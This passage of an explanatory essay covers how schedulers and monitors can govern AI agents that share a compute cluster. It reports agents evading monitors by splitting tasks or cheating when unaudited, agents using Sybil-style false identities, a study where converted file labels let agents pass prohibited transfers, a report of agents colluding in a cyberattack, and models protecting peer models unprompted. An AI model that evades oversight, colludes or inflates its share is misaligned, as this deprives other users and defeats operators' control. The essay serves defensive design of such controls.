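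An agent without its own budget saves nothing by being idle, but training can still produce free riders. An idle agent receives the same reward as its teammates, so training has little information to correct it with. Teams whose agents all share one design avoid this problem, because if the agents are all idle, the team produces nothing and the developers discard the design.

Using a single design has drawbacks too. Developers need to test many teams, and identical agents tend to crowd into the same choices. Reid and colleagues recommend mixing models because copies of one model share blind spots. Group rewards can also create conflict between teams, since a team that benefits only from its own success has a reason to take compute from others.

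### How one owner can pose as eleven

Equal shares depend on an accurate count of members. Suppose ten owners share a cluster, each with one agent, and the scheduler gives every registered agent an equal share. If one owner registers eleven agents, that owner gets 11 of the 20 shares, or 55%. Each of the other owners drops from 10% to 5%.

| Agents the dishonest owner registers | That owner's share | Share of each honest owner |
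|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 18% | 9% |
| 11 | 55% | 5% |
| 91 | 91% | 1% |

An agent can get more than its share of compute by registering extra agents under false identities, much as transposable elements spread by copying themselves around the genome. Registering another agent may take only a few lines of code. Max-min fairness and lotteries don't prevent this, since each false identity can follow the rules perfectly.

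In *The Sybil Attack* (2002), the computer scientist John Douceur proved that a large network without a central authority can't stop one party from posing as many, except under unrealistic conditions. One possible defence is to give every identity a task that one party couldn't do several times over, such as solving a hard puzzle within a time limit. But a party with eleven times the minimum computing power can solve eleven puzzles. If the tests take place at different times, it can pass as many as it likes with the same computer. On a shared cluster, the puzzles would also use up some of the compute they were meant to protect.

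Asking existing members to vouch for new ones doesn't solve the problem either. If three endorsements are enough to admit a member, three dishonest members can admit any number of false ones. Douceur concludes that the tests would work only if everyone had nearly the same resources and the whole network tested every identity at once. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* reviewed 90 papers and found that about half either recommended certification by a trusted authority or offered no solution.

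### Giving shares to owners instead of agents

A company or university that runs its own cluster already acts as a central authority because it decides who gets an account. It can give each owner a share and make all of that owner's agents divide it. An owner with a 10% share who runs eleven agents still gets 10% of the cluster, and each agent gets less than 1%. The Japanese villages that gave each household one share, regardless of household size, used the same rule. Owners can still cheat by borrowing a colleague's account, but they can't get more compute just by starting more agents.

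Reid and colleagues recommend linking every agent to an accountable owner and giving each running copy its own identifier. The link keeps owners from getting extra shares, and the identifiers let investigators find out which copy did what.

Both are much harder on the open internet. Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, had more than 1.5 million of them, but security researchers could identify only about 17,000 people behind them, about one for every 88 agents. The report treats this as some evidence of fabricated identities, although people can also run many agents openly. Limiting each person to one basic credential would help, but the usual checks rely on official documents, phone numbers or bank cards and are hard to do on a large scale. No widely trusted organisation issues identities to agents, and people who run agents on their own machines can decline to register them.

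The scheduler must also control the creation of sub-agents. If each agent starts two more and each of those does the same, the tenth generation alone has 1,024 agents. The total quota grows just as fast if every new agent brings its own, but stays fixed if each must take its quota from the agent that started it. Reid and colleagues also suggest caps on how many sub-agents can run at once, because even agents with tiny quotas can overload a scheduler with requests.

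### What hard limits cost

Unused quotas waste capacity, and agents' needs are unusually hard to predict. *AgentCgroup* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measured 144 runs of coding tasks. In the most extreme run, the agent used 264 MB of memory on average but briefly needed 4,060 MB, about 15 times as much. Setting its limit at the peak would leave more than 90% of the reserved memory unused, while setting it at the average would kill the agent during a burst and destroy its accumulated work.

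Past use is a poor guide to the right limit. Peak memory varied 20-fold between tasks, and three runs of one task took 222, 259 and 402 seconds because the agent solved it differently each time. Agents also repeated failed tests, sometimes without releasing the memory from earlier attempts, so a limit high enough for the first attempt could be too low by the fifth. Reserving 4 GB for every agent would have restricted the 128 GB test machine to 32 agents at once and left most of its processor capacity idle.

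*AgentLens* (2026) explains that ordinary limits fit agents badly because they usually apply to a single request or a stable program, whereas an agent keeps its working state over many requests and uses the local machine in irregular bursts. Zheng, Yang and colleagues propose setting limits for each tool an agent runs and letting the agent state what it will need. This reduces waste but brings back the problem of false claims about needs, which dominant resource fairness addresses for users who share a cluster. A scheduler could also lend idle capacity on short leases and take it back when the quota holder needs it.

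Central control also means that one fault can stop many agents. In the materials experiment, ten of the 16 agents lost between 14 and 15.6 hours each to a single batch of faults in the controlling software. Short leases spread such failures quickly. *A Deterministic Security Runtime for LLM Agents* (2026) describes a test in which all 16 agents on a shared system paused within eight seconds, when their ten-second leases ran out.

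A scheduler has one advantage over the honeybee workers that feed the larvae, because it has no offspring of its own to favour. But it stays neutral only while the agents can't alter it. An agent that can edit the quota file, create accounts or change the scheduler's code can raise its own limit. Organisations that use coding agents to maintain their computing systems would need to withhold those permissions or have someone else approve each change.

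## Do detection and punishment still work when agents can plan, copy themselves and collude?

A quota limits how much an agent can hold, but it doesn't stop the agent from marking routine work as urgent or getting another agent to run it. An operator has to detect such abuses and make them unprofitable. Honeybee workers and Spanish irrigators manage this, but under conditions that may not hold in a cluster of agents. Bees can't plan ways to evade policing, and a farmer can't copy himself or shed his identity.

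### How large does a penalty have to be?

*Crime and Punishment* (Becker 1974, first published in 1968) treats crime as an ordinary choice, in which a person offends if the expected benefit exceeds what the same time and resources would bring elsewhere. Suppose an agent can gain 40 GPU-hours by cheating and cares only about its average result. To deter it, the penalty must exceed the gain divided by the chance of detection, as in the pool of ten.

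| Chance of detection | Penalty must exceed | Penalty must exceed if the operator also takes back the gain |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 40 GPU-hours | 0 |
| 20% | 200 GPU-hours | 160 GPU-hours |
| 2% | 2,000 GPU-hours | 1,960 GPU-hours |

A penalty of 2,000 GPU-hours may be more than the agent has to lose, but higher penalties are still attractive because better detection costs money. Becker showed that if offenders care only about their average outcome, society loses least by catching almost nobody and punishing those few enormously. He also noted that people with experience of the courts commonly believe the certainty of punishment deters more than its severity. His model produces that effect only if offenders like taking risks, and an agent's attitude to risk may depend on its training and instructions.

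An agent that plans can choose when to cheat. If monitors catch 20% of abuses overall but inspect nothing at night, an agent that knows this can cheat at night without risk. Random audits remove this advantage if the operator picks which jobs to inspect only after they finish.

Audits work best against repeated cheating. *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws* (Stigler, 1974) gives the chance of catching an offender at least once in *n* offences as 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>, where *p* is the chance each time. If *p* is 2%, the chance is 64% after 50 offences. If 50 copies cheat once each, the chance of catching at least one is the same, but each copy looks like a first offender unless the operator adds up offences by owner.

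### Peer policing by signs that agents can change

An agent may be able to fool software that relies on labels, much as the Cape honeybee clone may fool workers by laying eggs that resemble a queen's.

*Multi-Agent AI Safety as an Institutional Design Problem* (Abdullah X, 2026) tested this with an agent that held a restricted file and had to choose a specialist to work on it. The best-paid option was to send the file to another organisation, which the rules prohibited without approval or an authorised clean-up. One guard program checked the file's current label, which an ordinary file conversion could change from "prohibited" to "allowed". Another checked the original restriction and any formal approval.

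In the 96 trials where a conversion could change the label, the guard that checked labels let through 22 violations, and the other guard let through none. DeepSeek V3.2 committed 18 of these and Mistral Small 4 the rest, while GPT-4.1 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite committed none. Nobody had told the models to look for a loophole. Abdullah X doesn't conclude that the models meant to deceive, but a guard with this flaw lets violations through whether or not the agent intends them.

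A scheduler likewise needs to check measured processor time and the owner's authorisation, in records that the agents can't edit.

### Watchers that resemble the watched

AI agents that watch one another may be copies of the same model, with the same blind spots. Similarly, one Tasmanian devil's immune system may fail to recognise another devil's tumour cells as foreign.

In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, an analysis for the Cooperative AI Foundation, Anderson (2026) argues that agents' failures can be highly correlated. When one copy of a model misbehaves in a situation, other copies in the same situation are likely to do the same. In mid-2026, a group of OpenAI agents colluded in a cyberattack on another company, and Anderson knows of no evidence that any of them tried to report or stop it.

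Watchers may also side with the agents they watch. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* reports that all eight models tested acted to protect another model without being asked.

Anderson recommends that monitors always be different models from the agents they watch, ideally from a different family, meaning a different line of models. How much this helps depends on how often each watcher errs and how far their errors overlap. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the exact relationship. If two watchers each miss a fraction *p* of offences and their errors have a correlation of *ρ*, the fraction that both miss is

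*p*² + *ρp*(1 − *p*)

The table applies this formula to some example error rates, using correlations that Gorbett and colleagues measured.

| Offences each watcher misses | Correlation between errors | Offences both miss |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0 (independent) | 1.0% |
| 10% | 0.26 (different families) | 3.3% |
| 10% | 0.36 (same family) | 4.2% |
| 5% | 0.36 (same family) | 2.0% |

Choosing a watcher from another family therefore helps less than halving each watcher's error rate. Gorbett and colleagues also found that family made little difference when 15 models judged whether statements were true. They used two methods to read the judgements from the models' internal activity. With the first, both models in a pair accepted 9.8% of the false statements when they came from the same family and 8.9% when they came from different families. With the second, mixed pairs did slightly worse, with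 8.9% compared with 8.4% for same-family pairs.

Other measurements show a larger gap between judges from the same model family and judges from different ones. In *SynthAVE* (2026), which used 21 AI judges to check product data, errors had a correlation of 0.53 within families and 0.34 across them. But adding judges soon adds little, even when the families differ. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), Kohli had nine models from seven families classify how pairs of sentences were related, then compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The nine models carried about as much information as 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, but if their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one. At the correlation Kohli measured, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only about 2.6 independent ones.

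Progress in AI may make this worse. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues studied more than 350 models and found that more accurate models made more similar mistakes, even when different companies built them. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from random guessing. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that errors became more alike as models became more capable.

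An AI judge may also favour answers from its own model. In *aipsy-judge* (2026), a Gemini judge gave Gemini's answers an average of 4.14 points, while two other judges gave them 3.16. Only part of this gap looks like favouritism, because the Gemini judge's scores were about 0.7 points higher than the other two judges' across all the answers.

These studies tested judgements about text, so their correlations may not apply to watchers looking for wasted compute. The studies still suggest that watchers should use different evidence as well as have different designs. A meter that counts GPU-hours doesn't share a language model's blind spots, and a person who audits a random sample of jobs can find abuses that every model missed.

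The evidence also has to cover what agents do as a group. Anderson points out that monitors can fail when agents divide a harmful task into harmless-looking parts. If an alarm goes off when an agent exceeds its share by 5 GPU-hours, ten agents can each exceed theirs by 4 and take 40 extra hours unnoticed. Adding up use by owner would catch this if all ten agents belong to one owner. If they belong to several, the operator also has to look for patterns across accounts.

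Training agents with penalties from an AI watcher carries another risk. Anderson warns that if cheating still brings a high reward, the agents can learn to cheat less visibly or to collude in hiding it. Frank's model of policing has a similar escalation, in which members compete harder to evade the police.

### When the power to punish becomes a weapon

An agent that can suspend its rivals has a reason to do so even when they haven't cheated. The apple-gathering agents that learned to remove one another did this, and so did the copies that shut down one another's programs on Anthropic's server. In some human experiments, participants also punished people who had contributed generously.

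Requiring several agents to agree on a punishment is a weak safeguard when agents can copy themselves. If any four agents could punish a member together, as in the model by Boyd and colleagues, an owner who registered four agents could punish any member.

False accusations also weaken deterrence. Stigler notes that convicting innocent people encourages crime, because obeying the law then gives less protection from punishment. Suppose a cheating agent has a 20% chance of being penalized, but rivals' false reports give an honest agent a 10% chance. Cheating then adds only 10 percentage points to the risk, so the penalty needed to deter a gain of 40 GPU-hours rises from 200 to 400 GPU-hours.

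The best response is to let agents report abuses but leave every sanction to the infrastructure, meaning the scheduler and the other programs that control the machine. A report would only trigger a check of the meters. Castellón rewarded accusers, but a cluster that did the same would need to be sure agents couldn't manufacture offences.

An agent can still finish its task after one of its actions is blocked. In Abdullah X's main experiment, the guard that checked original restrictions blocked at least one prohibited action in 51 of 384 trials, and in 44 of those the agent then finished the task in a permitted way. Owners would still need a quick way to appeal, because a faulty meter can get honest users punished more consistently than a jealous rival would.

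### Graduated sanctions and the cheap first offence

Small fines worked in Castellón partly because the same families returned to the canal year after year. Harré (2025), in *From Firms to Computation*, shows how penalties that grow with each offence can make cheating unprofitable. In the model, two players repeatedly face a prisoner's dilemma in which defecting saves a player one year of jail, whatever the other player does. An institution counts each player's defections and adds a penalty proportional to the count.

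If the penalty is half a year for each previous defection, the first defection saves a full year, the second saves half a year, the third saves nothing and the fourth makes the player worse off. A player who keeps the same record therefore gains 1.5 years by defecting twice and then stopping. A player who can take a new name after every second defection can repeat that gain indefinitely.

Harré expects AI systems that plan ahead to avoid even lightly punished offences, because they can foresee the heavier penalties that follow. This is plausible for an agent that will keep its record and go on needing the resource, but an agent that will finish its task within the hour can foresee that the heavier penalties will never reach it. The calculation also assumes that the institution notices every defection. If it penalises only one in five, the penalty has to exceed five years to deter them, which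 would take more than ten recorded offences.

Making the first penalty severe isn't a good solution. Stigler observes that a thief who will lose his hand for taking $5 might as well take $5,000. An agent that faces permanent shutdown for a small overrun has nothing more to lose by filling the whole queue. Severe first penalties would also fall on the many agents that overload a system by accident. Penalties can stay graduated if they rise with both the amount taken and the number of offences, counted across all of an owner's agents.

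### Reputation when names are cheap

Someone who cheats online can register again under a new name, much as the Cape honeybee clone moves to another colony after ruining one. Friedman and Resnick (2001) analyzed how this affects cooperation in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*.

In one model, players meet at random and can see the history attached to each other's names. If both cooperate, each earns 1. If only one cheats, the cheater earns 2 and the other loses 1. If both cheat, neither earns anything. When names are permanent, players can sustain almost complete cooperation by refusing to cooperate with anyone who cheated in the previous round. When new names are free, a player can cheat, earn 2 and return in the next round under a name with no record of cheating.

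The group can discourage cheaters from returning under new names by letting established players exploit newcomers until they have a good record. This also harms genuine newcomers, but no stable arrangement does much better in a large population where players sometimes make mistakes. The group loses about 1% of the possible gains from cooperation if 2% of its members are new each round, 5% if 10% are new and 11% if 20% are new. Agents that exist for a single task could push turnover above 20%.

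An entry fee can replace the dues, but Friedman and Resnick show that a fee large enough to stop wealthy players from cheating can keep poorer ones out. They prefer a trusted organisation that gives each person one permanent pseudonym for each community. The organisation checks who is applying, but encryption prevents it from learning which pseudonym the person received. For agents, the organisation would have to issue pseudonyms to owners, since anyone can start a new copy of a model. This would also limit identity splitting.

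Even a permanent record is useful only if the reports in it are accurate. eBay's founder had to urge users to leave negative comments, apparently because they feared getting negative comments in return. Agents with the same owner could also praise one another. Measurements of how much compute an agent uses are harder to fake than praise, so they are a better basis for its reputation.

When agents can copy themselves, it is harder to decide whose record should include an offence. If one copy misbehaves, others with the same instructions may do so too, so there is good reason to inspect them. But penalising everyone who uses the same model would punish owners whose agents have done nothing wrong.

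### Exclusion and agents with little to lose

The threat of exclusion worked on the Mbuti hunter Cephu because he needed the group. An agent with a short task may not need the group once it finishes, so the same threat might not deter it.

Suppose the operator bans an agent the first time it catches the agent cheating. With a 2% chance of detection each time, an agent can cheat 50 times on average before the ban. At 40 GPU-hours each time, it gains 2,000 GPU-hours, so the ban deters it only if continued access to the cluster is worth more than that.

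The law has a similar difficulty with people who can't pay for the harm they cause. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, notes that someone with assets of $30,000 will treat a liability of $100,000 as if it were $30,000. Likewise, an agent with 300 GPU-hours left in its quota will treat a fine of 2,000 GPU-hours as a fine of 300. At 2% detection, the expected penalty is then 6 GPU-hours, far below the gain of 40 from cheating, and detection would have to exceed 13% to deter it. If the agent needs only 50 of its 300 hours to finish, losing the other 250 doesn't matter to it, and detection would have to exceed 80%.

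Requiring a deposit can ensure that the penalty is collectable. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, finds that such requirements can improve behaviour but also exclude people with few assets. A deposit of 2,000 GPU-hours would shut many small research groups out of a cluster. If random audits raised detection from 2% to 20%, a deposit of just over 200 GPU-hours would deter the same overuse.

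Operators can also penalize the agent's owner, who usually has more to lose and will probably need the cluster again. The owner can choose another model, change the instructions or stop the agent. This works less well if owners can't tell what their agents are doing, so operators would need to show them how much their agents use and warn them before fines accumulate. Penalizing the owner also has little effect on an agent that disregards the owner's interests, so the infrastructure has to stop such an agent directly.

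### Could capable agents police one another better?

The abilities that help an agent evade punishment may also help it cooperate. An agent that can foresee the collapse of a shared pool has a reason to take less if it will need the pool later. It may also follow a rule more reliably once it understands what the rule covers.

Abdullah X's experiment gives some support for this. Models given a detailed rule explaining that converting a file doesn't remove its restrictions made no prohibited attempts in 384 trials. Those given a brief version committed 27 violations, and those given no rule committed 46. No guard enforced the rule in any of these cases, so the explanation alone made the difference. But getting approval lowered the payoff only from 10 to 9, so the models had little to gain by breaking the rule. The result is better evidence that clear rules prevent careless violations than that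 they restrain an agent with a lot to gain.

The truces among Mythos 5 agents in Anthropic's experiment suggest that capable agents can also keep agreements and settle conflicts. *AgentCity* (2026), which proposes a constitution for agents with different owners, cites a study that used five AI agents to repeat Ostrom's laboratory experiment. The agents achieved the maximum possible gain when they could make agreements and impose sanctions, but failed when they could only talk. People in the original experiment did well with talk alone, so agents may depend more on enforcement than people do.

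Detection is also easier on a cluster, which can measure every job, than on an irrigation canal, where no ditch-rider could watch every gate. For overruns that a meter can record, detection may come close to 100%, and a penalty just above the gain is then enough. AI watchers might help with the harder task of judging whether a job is worth running. Gorbett and colleagues trained a program to find errors that two models shared. Given one shared error and one correct agreement, it ranked the error as more suspicious 82% of the time on familiar kinds of data and 64% to 66% of the time on new kinds, compared with 50% for guessing.

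The ability to plan makes an agent more cooperative if it expects to stay in the group and to be caught if it takes too much, but more dangerous if it expects neither. An operator can influence both expectations by keeping a permanent record for each owner and auditing at random. Correlated behaviour is harder to manage. If copies of a model tend to act alike, they may keep an agreement for months and then all break it when circumstances change, so operators still need to monitor agents with good records.

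### Ostrom's principles without lasting members

Several researchers have proposed governing AI systems by Ostrom's principles. Harré adapts all eight, with sanctions ranging from mild correction to shutting a system down. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) includes compute among the resources a community might share and raises the question of who counts as a member. *Governed Collaborative Memory as Artificial Selection in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) applies some of the principles to agents' shared memory and leaves disputes to human judgement or an explicit procedure.

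Ostrom drew the principles from communities whose members expected to stay for generations. Some of them depend on that more than others.

| Principle | Does it need members with lasting stakes? | How it could work for agents on a cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Clear boundaries | No | The operator registers owners and links every agent to one |
| Rules that fit local conditions | No | Limits follow measured capacity, and owners who use more pay more |
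| Collective choice | Yes | Owners vote on the rules |
| Monitoring | Partly, because monitors need a reason to do the job well | Meters record use, and the people who run them answer to the owners |
| Graduated sanctions | Yes | Penalties accumulate on the owner's record |
| Conflict resolution | Partly, because someone must care about the outcome | Owners appeal, using logs as evidence |
| The right to organise | Yes | The institution that hosts the cluster respects rules the owners make |
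| Nested organisation | No | Limits apply to agents, owners and whole departments |

The comparison with Ostrom can also be too loose. Harré describes trading firms' circuit breakers and position limits as graduated sanctions. These controls automatically restrict trading programs at set levels of risk. But a position limit applies equally to first-time and repeat offenders, so it is more like a quota. It can therefore restrain a program that has no past offences and won't run again, which a true graduated sanction can't.

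Evidence that voting helps a group doesn't settle whether agents should vote on the rules. In simulations, letting agents vote made some shared resources last longer, and agents may know more than their owners about what a task requires. But if each agent had a vote, one owner with eleven agents could outvote nine owners with one agent each. Copies of an agent would add little independent judgement, and Rehm's agents changed their votes sharply when one sentence on the ballot changed. An agent about to stop running would also be voting on rules that would barely affect it.

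A better arrangement would let agents propose rules and predict their effects, while each owner has one vote. People who don't run agents but depend on the same machine need a say too. Harré would give everyone an AI system affects a say in making its rules, and cites an Amazon scheduling program that gave workers less than eight hours between shifts while following company policy. The workers did not help design the program, and he says their protests and absences contributed to its failure.
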